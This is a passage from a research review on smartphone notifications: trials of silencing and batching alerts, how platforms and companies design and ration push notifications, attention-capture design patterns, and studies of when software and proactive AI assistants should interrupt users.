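If most of the benefit comes from spending less time on the phone, then limiting that time should also help. Trials of such limits have had mixed results, partly because people don't keep to them. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 young adults. Asking them to cap their social media use at 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve their mental health. But the vast majority exceeded their caps, so the experiments are better evidence about the effect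 of asking people to cut back than of actually cutting back.

*Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* reviews a German trial that randomly assigned people to give up their smartphones for a week, use them for an hour less each day, or carry on as usual. Both restrictions improved life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. As with batching, though, the partial restriction did better than the total one, with stronger and more stable benefits four months later. However, the participants estimated their own phone use, and people are bad at estimating this.

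Notifications can help people use their phones less. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues, 2026) tested Wellspent, an app that shows a full-screen reminder when people exceed a time limit they have set themselves. In a three-week randomised trial with 70 iPhone users, the reminders cut use of each person's most problematic app by about 29 minutes a day. An earlier paper on the same project found no effect on overall wellbeing, though stress fell among people whose phone use was most problematic at the start. One of the authors works for the company that makes the app.

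*A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025) tested notifications that told people how long they had been using their apps. Weekly phone use fell from about 41.5 hours to 39, then rose to 42.5 when the notifications stopped. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But both studies suggest that the purpose of notifications matters as well as their number, since these alerts interrupted people to get them off the phone.

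Schools and universities can restrict a whole group at once. Dolan (2026), in *Massive field experiment suggests classroom phone bans modestly improve college grades*, reports on an experiment in which students put their phones in wooden boxes during lectures. Grades improved modestly, mostly among weaker students and first-years, and overall wellbeing did not suffer. For younger students, Colakoglu and van Golen find that school phone bans improve attention and engagement in class, but that their effects on mental health remain unclear. Putting phones away removes the temptation to check them as well as the alerts, so this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of notifications either. But it avoids one problem with trials on individuals, because students can't expect quick replies from classmates whose phones are also put away.

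### Who starts a phone session

The main objection to blaming notifications is that people mostly interrupt themselves. In Heitmayer's camera study, alerts prompted only 11% of phone use. Heitmayer told the London School of Economics that "users are distracting themselves" and that no designer can help someone who silences a phone and then keeps checking it. *Don't blame notifications*, in Such Science, quotes a comparison of this almost automatic checking to a smoker lighting a cigarette.

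Heitmayer's participants used their phones every 11 minutes on average, but an alert prompted them only about once every hour and a half. If silencing a phone removed only the uses prompted by alerts, it would make little difference to total use. Dekker and colleagues logged people's phone use and found that silencing did make little difference.

But if past alerts trained people to check, the habit could easily outlast a week without them, especially since people still find new messages when they open the app. On this view, Dekker's result shows only that the habit doesn't disappear quickly. Participants felt that checking had become less habitual, which might be an early sign of change or just a result of thinking about their phones every day for a diary.

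The unlock counts from the batching trial give some support to the idea that alerts affect unprompted checking. People with three deliveries a day unlocked their phones about 20 fewer times than people with normal notifications. If alerts had prompted only 11% of unlocks, as in Heitmayer's sample, eliminating those would have reduced the count by only about six. People who received no notifications unlocked their phones 11 fewer times, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the batches may have reduced unprompted checks too, perhaps because people saw little point in looking at 2pm when the next delivery was due at 3pm. But unlocks varied so much from person to person that the overall difference between the four groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

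Other evidence counts against the idea that design creates checking habits from the start. *(Dis)engagement by design* (2026), a University of Amsterdam doctoral thesis that includes controlled field experiments, concludes that features such as personalised feeds do a lot to sustain established habits but seem to matter less while a habit is forming. That conclusion mainly concerns personalisation, though, and notifications might work differently. A direct test would turn alerts on for some people and off for others from the day they install an app, then compare how often the two groups check it months later.

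Removing alerts may not be enough to break the habit of checking a phone, even if alerts caused it. People who want to check less probably also need to make checking harder, or to know when the next messages will arrive so that they have less reason to check.

### How far the trials agree

The trials support reducing alerts more clearly than eliminating them. Silencing all alerts increased fear of missing out in both trials that measured it, and neither found that people concentrated better. The students who improved in Kushlev's trial also put their phones out of sight, in addition to silencing alerts, and their gains were small. Delivering notifications three times a day had the best results of any change to notifications alone, but those results come mainly from one two-week trial with about 60 people in each group.

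Notifications could still do harm that these trials missed. Four of the trials lasted between one and three weeks, which may be too short for habits and other people's expectations to change. Fear of missing out might also fade as people learn that little goes wrong when they answer late. The trials that changed only notifications measured attention with questionnaires, which could miss a gain as small as the one Castelo's picture test detected. They also involved students and other adults, so they provide little evidence about teenagers, who may receive more messages and have more to lose socially by missing them.

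Most importantly, the trials treated all notifications alike. Most people wouldn't worry about missing a shop's discount offer, but they would want to know immediately if their child was ill. A better system might deliver urgent messages at once, hold others for a few set times and drop advertising. It could include AI summaries, which are a form of batching. Fitz and colleagues call for systems that account for how relevant each notification is to the user at that moment. They also suggest testing batching on whole teams or organisations, where slow replies would worry people less because everyone would get their messages at the same times.

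## Which design choices decide how often a phone interrupts?

In the trials, researchers set the rules for when people's phones could alert them. In ordinary use, the app maker's settings apply until the phone's owner changes them, which gives the maker an advantage.

### Permission and defaults

An iPhone app needs the user's permission before it can show alerts in the usual way. Most Android apps could send them without asking until 2022, when Android 13 introduced a similar request for newly installed apps. Apple and Google write the text of the request, but the app's maker chooses when it appears. Many makers first show their own screen describing the benefits of alerts, such as knowing when a parcel will arrive.

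This extra screen also lets the maker ask more than once. An iPhone normally shows the official request only once per app, and anyone who refuses has to go into the settings to change their answer. Tapping "Not now" on the maker's own screen doesn't trigger the official request, so the app can ask again a week later. Once granted, permission lasts until the owner withdraws it.

Allowing an app to send alerts affects how much people use it. For the Engaging News Project's *Mobile News Notifications*, researchers asked some people to install a news app and allow its alerts, and others to install it without them. Those asked to allow alerts reported using the app more often.

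Permission to send notifications can cover everything from a friend's message to a promotion, so the app's own defaults matter too. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) reports that most of Twitter's notifications told people that another user had interacted with them. By default, Twitter also sent people push notifications chosen by an algorithm. It also filtered out low-quality notifications by default, so defaults can reduce interruptions as well as add them.

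Companies change these defaults when they see a benefit. According to *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020), LinkedIn sent many new members no notifications until it tried sending one or two push notifications in their first week. Average use rose, mainly because the members who had been most likely to drop out used LinkedIn more.

### Ranking, badges and previews

Much of the ranking happens before anything reaches the phone. LinkedIn may have hundreds of possible notifications for one person. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that scores them all, keeps the best one, and then chooses between sending a push notification, showing a badge and sending nothing.

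iPhones and Android phones can stack notifications from the same app. Stacking tidies the screen, but each new message may still make a sound. Recent versions of Android can lower the volume when one app sends many alerts in quick succession.

A badge makes no sound, so it mostly affects people who are already looking at their phones, but it can still change what they do next. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, cite an experiment at Pinterest in which badges initially raised the number of daily users by 7%. The gain later shrank to 2.5%, but the experiment ran for more than a year, so the effect was not just novelty. Somebody who unlocks the phone to check a bus timetable may notice a badge and stay longer than planned, and a log of sounds and vibrations would miss that effect.

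More visits don't necessarily mean better notifications. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) reports that one LinkedIn model based on badge counts increased use of the site but reduced the share of notifications that people clicked. According to the paper, this suggests that the model may have made the experience worse.

Previews can save people a visit to the app. Someone who sees "Running ten minutes late" in a notification doesn't need to open the app, as they would if it said only "You have a new message". Owners can hide the text on the lock screen to protect their privacy. But a company that judges its notifications by how many people open them has a reason to leave out the useful part.

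### Turning alerts off

Turning off all of an app's alerts is often easier than turning off one kind. On an iPhone, the owner can silence an entire app in a few taps, starting from one of its notifications. To stop promotions but keep delivery updates, they usually have to find the right menu inside the app, if it has one.

Android has offered finer control since 2017. Developers sort notifications into categories, which Google calls channels, and the phone's owner can silence one channel without affecting the others. Once the owner has changed a channel's settings, the app can't change them back. But the developer still decides what goes in each channel, so if a shop puts its promotions and delivery updates in the same one, customers can't silence the promotions without also silencing the delivery updates.

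Both systems also have controls that cover many apps at once. Apple's Focus modes, introduced in 2021, let only chosen people and apps send alerts during activities such as work or sleep, and can switch on automatically by time or place. Android's Do Not Disturb can also let chosen people and apps through. Apple's Scheduled Summary holds notifications from chosen apps and delivers them at set times, much like the three daily deliveries in the Indian trial, except that owners can change the settings.

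Apple also lets developers label notifications by urgency. Those marked "time sensitive" can break through a Focus mode or skip the summary if the owner allows it. "Critical" alerts, meant for matters such as health and safety, can sound even on a muted phone, and developers need Apple's approval to send them. Apple has rules for time-sensitive alerts, but developers apply the label themselves, so the system depends partly on their honesty about what is urgent.

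Even good notification controls don't help people who are afraid to use them. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *I Want It to Do More Than Deliver*, interviewed 13 smartphone users in Taiwan about problems with their notifications. The most common complaint was that there were too many, with important ones buried among irrelevant recommendations. Yet participants hesitated to reduce them in case they missed something, and one said that muting an app could lead to checking it repeatedly. Thirteen interviews can't show how common this hesitation is, but it is consistent with the trials in which silencing notifications made people anxious.

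### When it pays to send

For messages between people, the sender is a person and the app only passes the message on. For recommendations, reminders and promotions, software often makes the decision. A model predicts how likely someone is to open the notification, based on things like what it says and how the person responded to earlier ones. In its simplest form, the rule is to send if

*p* × *v* > *q* × *L*

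Here *p* is the chance that the person opens the notification, *v* is what an open is worth to the company, *q* is the chance that the person responds by turning alerts off, and *L* is what the company then loses. *L* can be large because the company permanently loses a way of reaching that person, as Yan explains in *Push Notifications*.

Suppose an app sends an alert to a million people, 2% (20,000) open it, and 0.05% (500) turn the app's alerts off. If each open earns the company 5 cents and each person who turns alerts off costs it $1 in future income, the company gains $1,000 and loses $500, for a profit of $500. There are 40 opens for every person who turns alerts off, so sending the alert is profitable as long as each of those people costs the company less than 40 opens earn.

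If the alert took one second from each of the 980,000 people who didn't open it, they lost 272 hours in total. At $10 an hour, that time is worth about $2,700, more than five times the company's profit. The people who opened the alert may have benefited, but they would have to gain about 11 cents each for the total benefits, including the company's profit, to outweigh the loss. The actual loss could be much smaller, since some phones were on silent and some people may have learned what they needed from the preview. But even if it were ten times larger, the company would make the same $500, because its calculation leaves out the time lost by people who neither open the alert nor turn it off.

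The company can also overestimate its own gain. If 15,000 of the 20,000 people would have opened the app that day anyway, the notification produced only 5,000 extra visits, worth $250, and the company lost money by sending it.

Instagram sends a daily digest of stories that people haven't yet watched. Its old model predicted clicks, so many digests went to people who used Instagram a lot and would have seen the stories anyway (Meta, 2022). To measure the digests' effect, Meta ran an experiment that dropped half of them at random. It used the results to train a model that predicts how much a digest raises a person's chance of being active, then sent only the digests with the largest predicted effects. Meta says this substantially reduced the number sent without reducing how much people used Instagram. The change served both the company and its users, because many of the digests had been useless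 to both.

### What the algorithms aim for

A system that considers only the next response will always send a notification. As O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Should I send this notification?*, a notification has some chance of being opened if it goes out and none if it doesn't, while the harm comes later. Small risks also add up. If a daily alert leads 0.05% of its remaining recipients to turn alerts off each time, about 17% will have done so after a year.

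Twitter used to send a notification only if the predicted chance of the user opening it was high enough, with a daily limit for each type of user. O'Brien and colleagues built a system that also considered how a notification might affect responses to later ones. In Twitter's records, people who had ignored several notifications in a row were less likely to open the next one. They may have learned from useless notifications to stop looking, or they may just have been busy that week. The researchers therefore tried different assumptions about how much of the pattern was cause and effect, and tested the resulting rules on Twitter users for 33 days.

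| Change from Twitter's existing rule | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, same daily limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Send everything, limit raised by two | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.50% |
| Look ahead, assuming 20% is causal | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| Look ahead, assuming 40% is causal | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |

O'Brien and colleagues consider the 20% version the best because it sent fewer notifications and slightly increased the number of daily users. But sending everything increased daily users more. Judging by the figures, people opened the extra notifications only about a sixth as often as the usual ones, but the extra ones still brought people to Twitter. The number of people who kept notifications on did not change by a statistically significant amount, though so few people turn them off that a real effect would be hard to detect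 in 33 days.

The 40% version sent 13% fewer notifications, but total opens fell by only about half a percent, so people would have ignored almost all the missing notifications. Most users would probably welcome that change, but a company that aims to maximize daily users would reject it.

*A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok, that decides whether to send a notification and when to consider the next one. Its score makes the trade-off explicit by adding a reward when a person becomes active and subtracting a weighted penalty when a person turns notifications off. During training, the penalty's weight varied between 0 and 1. If both events count as one point before weighting, as the formulas suggest, losing permission to notify someone never counts for more than getting one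 person to open the app that day.

In a 14-day randomised test, the system increased the number of days on which people used Douyin by 0.28%, and 1.9% fewer people turned notifications off. It also spaced notifications out, cutting the share that came within 20 minutes of the previous one by 36%. The share of people who received more than 30 a day fell by 9%, and fewer people received none.

The system is meant to bring people back to Douyin. If heavy users haven't opened the app by the evening, the system becomes more likely to approve a notification, because one is then especially likely to work. Some of these users may have forgotten about the app, but others may be trying to spend an evening without it.

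Other companies restrain how many notifications they send. Kuaishou, another Chinese video app, gives each person a daily quota. *TIM* (2024) describes how it spreads the quota over the day to get as many clicks as possible, with a penalty for bunching notifications together. LinkedIn's newer system penalizes volume, partly to allow for people's limited attention. In a week-long test, Ocejo and colleagues found that it increased visits by 0.72% while sending 1.68% fewer notifications than the previous system. These penalties come closest to accounting for the burden on people who ignore an alert, but each company sets the size of its own penalty and judges the result largely by visits and clicks.

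Apps can also design notifications to increase something other than visits. Duolingo sends language learners a daily practice reminder and uses a bandit algorithm to choose the wording. The algorithm tries different types of reminder and gradually sends more of the ones that lead to the most completed lessons.

Duolingo's engineers analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. Some learners finish a lesson whatever the reminder says, so the engineers compared each message only with others sent to the same type of learner. Messages also lost their effect with repetition, so the engineers made the algorithm that chooses reminders avoid recently sent ones. Learners then completed lessons more often. A completed lesson is probably closer to what learners want than a click is, although it also serves Duolingo. The algorithm did not decide whether to send a reminder at all.

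### Facebook's year of fewer notifications

The best evidence that sending fewer notifications can benefit the sender comes from a Facebook experiment, which Meta described in 2022 and Sigerson and colleagues summarise. The experiment filtered people's notifications so that they received only relevant ones. These people spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more time on it than the comparison group.

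A short test would have led to the opposite conclusion. Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less, so a company could easily reject a change like this before the benefit appears. The effect may have reversed because people start paying attention to notifications again once most are worth reading, which would fit the pattern at Twitter.

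Such reversals seem to be rare, though. *Evaluating for the Long Term* is based on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that short and long experiments usually point in the same direction, and that the exceptions get more publicity because they are more interesting. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But the experts said that changes to the quality or relevance of content were one of the main exceptions. Three weeks after YouTube began to rank "trashy" videos lower, for example, its watch time was down 0.5%, but by three months it had more than recovered.

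The Facebook experiment shows that senders' and users' interests don't always conflict, at least over a year and when the company removes the least relevant notifications. It doesn't show that users were better off, because Meta measured time spent on Facebook, and many people already feel they spend too much time on their phones. Better notifications could make an app more useful, or they could just bring people back more effectively.

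Airship (2026), which sells notification software, reports that businesses that already sent many notifications sent even more over the past year, while those that sent few cut back. Media companies sent each user an average of about 360 notifications a month, or 12 a day.

### Are notifications like slot machines?

Critics often compare phones to slot machines because both give variable, or unpredictable, rewards. The idea comes from animal experiments. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, a post about the Indian trial, describes pigeons that learned to peck a lever for food. After the food stopped, pigeons that had received it only some of the time kept pecking longer than those that had received it every time. Similarly, someone who sometimes finds a welcome message might keep checking even when most checks bring nothing.

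The comparison to a slot machine fits notifications less well than some other parts of a phone. A slot machine pays out after an unpredictable number of plays, so playing more brings more wins. Messages arrive when somebody sends them, and checking more often doesn't bring more of them. Psychologists treat these as different reward schedules, and animals generally respond faster when the reward depends on how many times they respond, as it does with a slot machine. An audible alert also removes some of the uncertainty, because people who hear it know that something has arrived, though not whether it is worth reading. Refreshing a social media feed is more like playing a slot machine, since each refresh may bring up something new.

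Much of the support for the claim is theoretical. *Problematic Smartphone Use Leads to Behavioral and Cognitive Self-Control Deficits* bases the comparison on general principles of learning, which it says affect some people more than others. *Hypernatural Monitoring* explains notifications in terms of the brain's reward circuits but acknowledges that the exact nature of smartphone addiction is unknown.

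Experiments have tested parts of the idea. PsyPost (2018) reports on 76 students who went three hours without food and two without their phones, then played a game similar to a slot machine to win snacks or phone time. They tended to work harder for phone time than for snacks. This shows that people will work for access to their phones, but not that unpredictable alerts are the reason. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a review, cites an analysis of four social media datasets in which people adjusted the timing of their posts to the social rewards they received, as theories of reward learning predict. The review calls this "initial suggestive" evidence, and the analysis concerns posting rather than checking. The review also mentions that a co-founder of Tinder acknowledged drawing on behaviourist research, which is evidence of the designers' intentions rather than the effect on users.

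The Indian batching trial comes closest to directly testing the slot-machine claim, but its groups differed in both how often and how predictably notifications arrived. A proper test would send two groups the same number of equally interesting notifications, one at regular times and the other at irregular times, and count how often each group checks their phones without being prompted. Until someone runs that test, the claim remains a reasonable but unproven hypothesis about notifications.

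### When a notification counts as attention capture

In *Defining and Identifying Attention Capture Deceptive Designs in Digital Interfaces*, Monge Roffarello, Lukoff and De Russis (2023) reviewed 43 papers selected from 1,334 search results. They define an attention capture deceptive design as a recurring pattern that exploits psychological weaknesses to capture attention, and that often makes people lose track of their goals and time, lose their sense of control, and regret it later.

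Their five criteria cover both methods and effects. The methods are exploiting known biases and automating the experience so that people make fewer decisions. The effects are forgetting what one came to do, losing the sense of time and control, and feeling regret. Using these criteria, they identified 11 patterns, including endless scrolling, videos that play automatically, and accounts that are hard to close. Three of the patterns directly involve notifications:

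- *Recapture notifications* try to bring back someone who has left the app, often with recommended content or news of other people's activity.
- *Fake social notifications* present something as social contact when it isn't, or report activity around content the person has never interacted with.
- *Playing by appointment* makes people return at times the service chooses. BeReal, for example, sends a notification at a random time each day asking people to post.

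Monge Roffarello and colleagues classify fake social notifications as deceptive and the other two as seductive, meaning that they tempt people without misleading them. They suggest that deceptive designs are often easier to regulate. But the line between deceptive and seductive isn't always clear. One of their examples of a fake social notification is Telegram's message that a contact has just joined, with an invitation to say hello. The contact really has joined, but the message may mislead people into thinking that the contact wants to talk.

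Facebook's Messenger sent similar notifications. According to Engadget's *Facebook will send fewer 'you are now connected' Messenger reminders* (2018), the company said many people appreciated them, but it would use machine learning to send fewer to people who enjoyed them less. People could plausibly react either way to the same notification, so it is hard to classify one by its text alone.

The classification provides useful vocabulary, but it doesn't measure harm. Monge Roffarello and colleagues describe their patterns as ideal types, with no strict rules for what belongs in each, and stress that the same feature can be harmful in one context and helpful in another. The number of papers that mention a pattern shows how much researchers have discussed it, not how common it is. The categories are also still changing. *Unveiling the Expanding Landscape of Attention-Capture Damaging*, by Gomes,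 Correia and colleagues, sorts such patterns into cognitive manipulation, compulsive engagement and disruption of healthy use.

Judged by their purpose, many of the notifications these companies' algorithms send would count as recapture notifications. Zhang and colleagues say that push notifications are meant to reach people outside the app and bring them back. LinkedIn's messages to new members do the same, but *Fairness through Experimentation* presents them as a way of helping more people benefit from the site. Visit counts can't show which description is right, because they rise whether people are glad to return or regret it. To find out, the companies would have to ask people which notifications they want to keep, and measure whether they are still glad of them some weeks later.

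## Can software tell when an interruption is worth it?

The algorithms at Twitter and LinkedIn estimate a notification's value to the company, but software can also estimate its value to the recipient. Researchers at Microsoft worked out how to do this in 1999, and later systems have become fairly good at finding moments when people are free. Judging whether a message is worth the interruption is harder, and researchers still have no agreed way to check these judgments.

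### Weighing benefit against cost

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, argue that a computer should alert its user only if the expected benefit of doing so now exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. In the simplest case, the rule is to interrupt if

*p* × *D* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that a message is urgent, *D* is how much a delay would harm the user if it is urgent, and *C* is how much the interruption would harm them.

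Suppose a message has a 20% chance of being urgent, and a delay would then cost the user 10 units. Alerting the user now is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. If an interruption costs 3 in the middle of a task and 0.5 at a break between tasks, the system should wait for the break. But each of these figures is an estimate, and the right decision depends on the true ones:

| True situation | Value of alerting now | Net gain in mid-task | Net gain at a break |
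|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 2 | −1 | +1.5 |
| 40% chance of being urgent | 4 | +1 | +3.5 |
| 4% chance of being urgent | 0.4 | −2.6 | −0.1 |
| Delay would cost 20 | 4 | +1 | +3.5 |
| Delay would cost 2 | 0.4 | −2.6 | −0.1 |
| Mid-task interruption costs 1.5 | 2 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

Many errors are harmless. With the original values, the system should wait for a break whenever the chance of urgency is between 5% and 30%, so confusing 10% with 20% doesn't change the decision. Mistaking concentration for a break is worse, because the interruption then does 3 units of harm for 2 units of benefit.

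How much a delay matters also depends on when the user would have seen the message anyway, so Horvitz and colleagues estimate how soon the user will next check without an alert. If the user will probably check in five minutes, an alert helps very little, even for an important message. People who check their phones constantly benefit least from alerts.

### How long to wait

Waiting for a break may be better even when the rule favours interrupting mid-task. Delivering a message with a 40% chance of being urgent gains 1 unit mid-task but 3.5 units at a break, provided the break comes before the message loses much of its value.

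Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, analyse a compromise: hold the message until the user is free or a time limit runs out. Suppose breaks come at random, every two minutes on average, and waiting for one saves 2.5 units (3 minus 0.5). Each further minute of waiting is worth about 1.25 units, so the system should keep waiting if the message loses value more slowly than that. The message with a 40% chance of being urgent would lose only about 0.07 units a minute if the loss built up evenly over an hour.

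Some messages lose value suddenly. A reminder about a 3pm meeting can wait at 2.30 but not at 2.58. For such messages, the best policy is often to look for a break in the user's activity until the loss per minute of delay reaches the threshold, and then to interrupt anyway.

Breaks seem to come often. Achloptas and Horvitz analysed 4,803 busy spells among 113 Microsoft employees and found that the spells lasted 43 seconds on average and mostly ended within two minutes. However, the employees had defined "busy" by rules about which program was open and whether the computer detected conversation, so switching windows for a moment could end a busy spell without a real break in thought. In a smaller study, two employees watched videos of themselves at work and marked when an interruption would have been most disruptive. These periods averaged 21 seconds for a program manager but 202 seconds for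 a software developer.

### Signs that someone is busy

The 1999 system estimated what the user was doing from their calendar, the time of day, sounds in the office, and activity on the computer. It assigned a probability to each activity, such as writing or browsing, and used those probabilities to calculate a weighted average of the activities' interruption costs. With a 70% chance that the user was writing (cost 3) and a 30% chance of browsing (cost 0.5), the expected cost would be 2.25. To set such costs, Microsoft's researchers asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid an interruption in each situation. One person's answers don't easily apply to another. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field, describes research in which some people didn't mind interruptions at work while others found them very disruptive.

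To estimate the benefit, Horvitz and colleagues trained a program on about 1,500 emails sorted into high and low priority. It used clues such as whether the sender worked at the same organisation, whether the email had only one recipient, and whether it contained phrases like "as soon as possible". Its urgency scores for 200 new emails correlated very closely (0.9) with one researcher's ratings, but the emails came from the inbox of a single person who had helped build the system. On its page for *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Microsoft describes the resulting program, Priorities, as an ancestor of Outlook's Focused Inbox.

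Software can also watch which programs people use. Grover, Rowan and colleagues (2020), in *Design and Evaluation of Intelligent Agent Prototypes for Assistance with Focus*, tested an assistant on 40 office workers for three weeks. During a scheduled task, the assistant offered to set a timer for a short break if the worker had spent at least half of the past five minutes on social media, shopping, news or music sites. A rule like this can't distinguish a worker wasting time on a news site from one who needs it for a report.

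### Lamps, clicks and surveys

Züger, Corley and colleagues, in *Reducing Interruptions at Work*, tested FlowLight, a desk lamp that showed coworkers whether someone was busy. It turned red when a person's keyboard and mouse activity was high compared with their own recent levels. The researchers installed it for 449 workers at one company in 12 countries. Among the 36 who kept usable logs, recorded interruptions fell 46%, from 4.1 a day to 2.2. The study had no comparison group, and workers may have recorded fewer interruptions partly because they got tired of keeping the log.

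In a survey, 71% of users agreed that the lamp showed their availability accurately, but 64% mentioned times when it didn't. One user said it was mostly green during debugging, when interruptions hurt a lot, and sometimes red during undemanding emails. Someone who is thinking hard may not touch the keyboard.

FlowLight's task was easier than a notification system's, because it only estimated how disruptive an interruption would be. Colleagues decided whether their question justified interrupting, and they still interrupted people whose lamps were red when something was urgent.

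The largest field tests involved news notifications from Yahoo! JAPAN's Android app. In *Attention and Engagement-Awareness in the Wild* (2017), Okoshi, Tsubouchi and colleagues used phone sensors to look for good moments to interrupt and held notifications until one came. In a three-week study with more than 680,000 users, this cut the time people took to respond by 49.7%. The notifications arrived about four minutes late on average, but in most cases people opened them sooner than they would have without the delay. *Real-World Product Deployment of Adaptive Push Notification Scheduling on Smartphones* (Okoshi, Tsubouchi and Tokuda, 2019) reports that a redesigned system raised the click rate by as much as 60.7% in a test with 382,518 users. Yahoo! JAPAN then switched the system on for everyone.

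These results show that software can find moments when people respond quickly, but those may not be the moments when an interruption is least disruptive. The first system learned from moments when a user clicked a notification within ten seconds (Tsubouchi and Okoshi, 2017, *People's Interruptibility in-the-wild*). A person might click that fast because they were free or because they were bored with a task they needed to finish. The sender benefits either way, so a system trained on clicks may go back to serving the senders' goals.

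Even for senders, the moment someone starts using their phone isn't always a good time for a notification. *Not So Timely* (2025), using data from a large Chinese notification platform, finds that notifications sent just as the screen turned on reduced daily use of the app that sent them. Perhaps people who had just picked up their phones already had something else in mind.

In *AttenTrack*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure concentration more directly. Ten seconds after a notification arrived, their app asked people to rate their focus from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained a model to predict the ratings from how people had handled the notification and from other phone data, without using the notification's content.

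A model's precision is the share of the moments it picks that are correct, and its recall is the share of the correct moments that it finds. The F1 score combines the two. When set up to time interruptions, AttenTrack had a recall of 86% and an F1 score of 80%, which implies a precision of about 75%. It needed no earlier data about the user, so it could work on a new phone. But the ratings came from surveys that people had to notice and answer, so the study probably missed many of the moments when they were most absorbed. It's also hard to tell why someone ignored an alert, because only about 55% of people's responses to notifications depended mainly on their own state. When they weren't focused, the type of notification mattered more.

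### Offering help without being asked

The same reasoning applies to proactive assistants, AI systems that contact a user or start work without a fresh request. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, shows how to calculate when unrequested help is worthwhile. If wanted help is worth *B* and unwanted help costs *F*, the assistant should act when the chance that the user wants it is higher than

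*F* ÷ (*F* + *B*)

With *B* at 4 and *F* at 1, the threshold is 20%. If the user is deep in another task and *F* rises to 6, the threshold rises to 60%.

An assistant can also ask before acting. An unnecessary question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but having to answer one makes wanted help slightly less useful. Horvitz therefore sets two thresholds. The assistant does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the higher one. Questions interrupt people too, so a system may also need a cap on how many optional questions it can ask during a task.

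Horvitz applied this to LookOut, a program that offered to schedule meetings mentioned in emails. It learned from users how long to wait before offering, since people took longer to read long emails. *PRISM*, a newer framework for proactive assistants, uses much the same rule. It estimates how likely the user is to accept help, and intervenes only if that likelihood exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed chance to help.

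### No agreed measure of success

In *When Should the Agent Speak?* (2026), Tao An surveys research on when always-on assistants, such as those in smart glasses, should speak, and finds two groups of researchers that have hardly cited each other. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers rigorously studied the downsides of interrupting people but had no software capable of giving much help. Since 2024, researchers have had capable assistants but have dealt with those downsides only in pieces. For example, some penalise false alarms, while others count the user's mental load or the computing power used.

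According to An, the main obstacle is evaluation. Mobile health apps can learn good timing through experiments. For example, an exercise app can randomize whether it sends a prompt, then count the steps its user takes over the next half hour. If prompts work better at lunchtime than during meetings, the app can adjust. This method depends on a short-term outcome that researchers have validated as a sign of the benefit they want. A general assistant has no such outcome to measure, because it might help with an email one moment and a travel plan the next.

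Whether someone accepts a suggestion is an imperfect measure of whether the interruption was worth it. People may accept a suggestion and still lose their train of thought, or dismiss one that proves useful an hour later. Asking them what they want isn't fully reliable either. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people make 750 comparisons between imagined situations and found that participants misjudged when they would want help with drafting.

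One paper proposes a benchmark that penalizes assistants for interrupting, and used 131.5 hours of labelled data to check that its scores could be used to distinguish timing policies. This is a useful first step, but it doesn't show that people would be better off with the highest-scoring policies.

### Benchmarks of when to act

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, recorded with a screenshot every second. The benchmark splits proactive help into two tasks, predicting when a person needs it and producing something useful. About a quarter of its 28,528 events involved an AI model, and these show when people sought help on their own.

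People's requests came in bursts, with long gaps between them. The researchers measured this with a burstiness score:

*B* = (*σ* − *μ*) ÷ (*σ* + *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average gap between requests and *σ* is the standard deviation of the gaps. Perfectly regular requests score −1, purely random ones score about 0, and requests in strong bursts score close to 1. The real users scored 0.787, so the standard deviation was more than eight times the average gap. Users simulated by a language model, which chose from the same possible moments, scored only 0.166. An assistant trained on simulated users might therefore keep offering help through long periods when real people want none. Models did predict better when they trained on real data, and when they could use a person's longer history.

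But a request for help doesn't prove that the person would have welcomed an offer a moment earlier, when they might have preferred to work out the question themselves. The data also can't show when people would have welcomed help they hadn't thought to ask for.

Tang and colleagues cite several studies of the harm interruptions cause, but the F1 score still counts a needless interruption and a missed chance to help as equally bad, whatever the user is doing. Under Horvitz's rule, the weight given to each error should depend on the user's situation.

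Deciding when to act may not require a large language model. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a map of each user's activity, which linked events to the files, programs and web pages involved. The small model decides whether to use a language model and which items to send it. It took 11 milliseconds per event and was better than eight other methods at ranking moments when help was needed above those when it wasn't. The language-model methods took between 4 and 353 times as long. A model this small can run on a laptop, so software could monitor activity without sending all of it to a remote server.

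With this controller, F1 scores rose for all 14 language models tested, by 16.7 points on average. Better timing seems to account for only a small part of that gain. When Liu and colleagues kept the selected context but called on the language model at every event, the average score fell by only 3.2 points. This may be partly because moments that called for help outnumbered the others in the training data. If the test data were similar, a system that never stayed silent would lose few points, even though it would interrupt people far too often in ordinary life.

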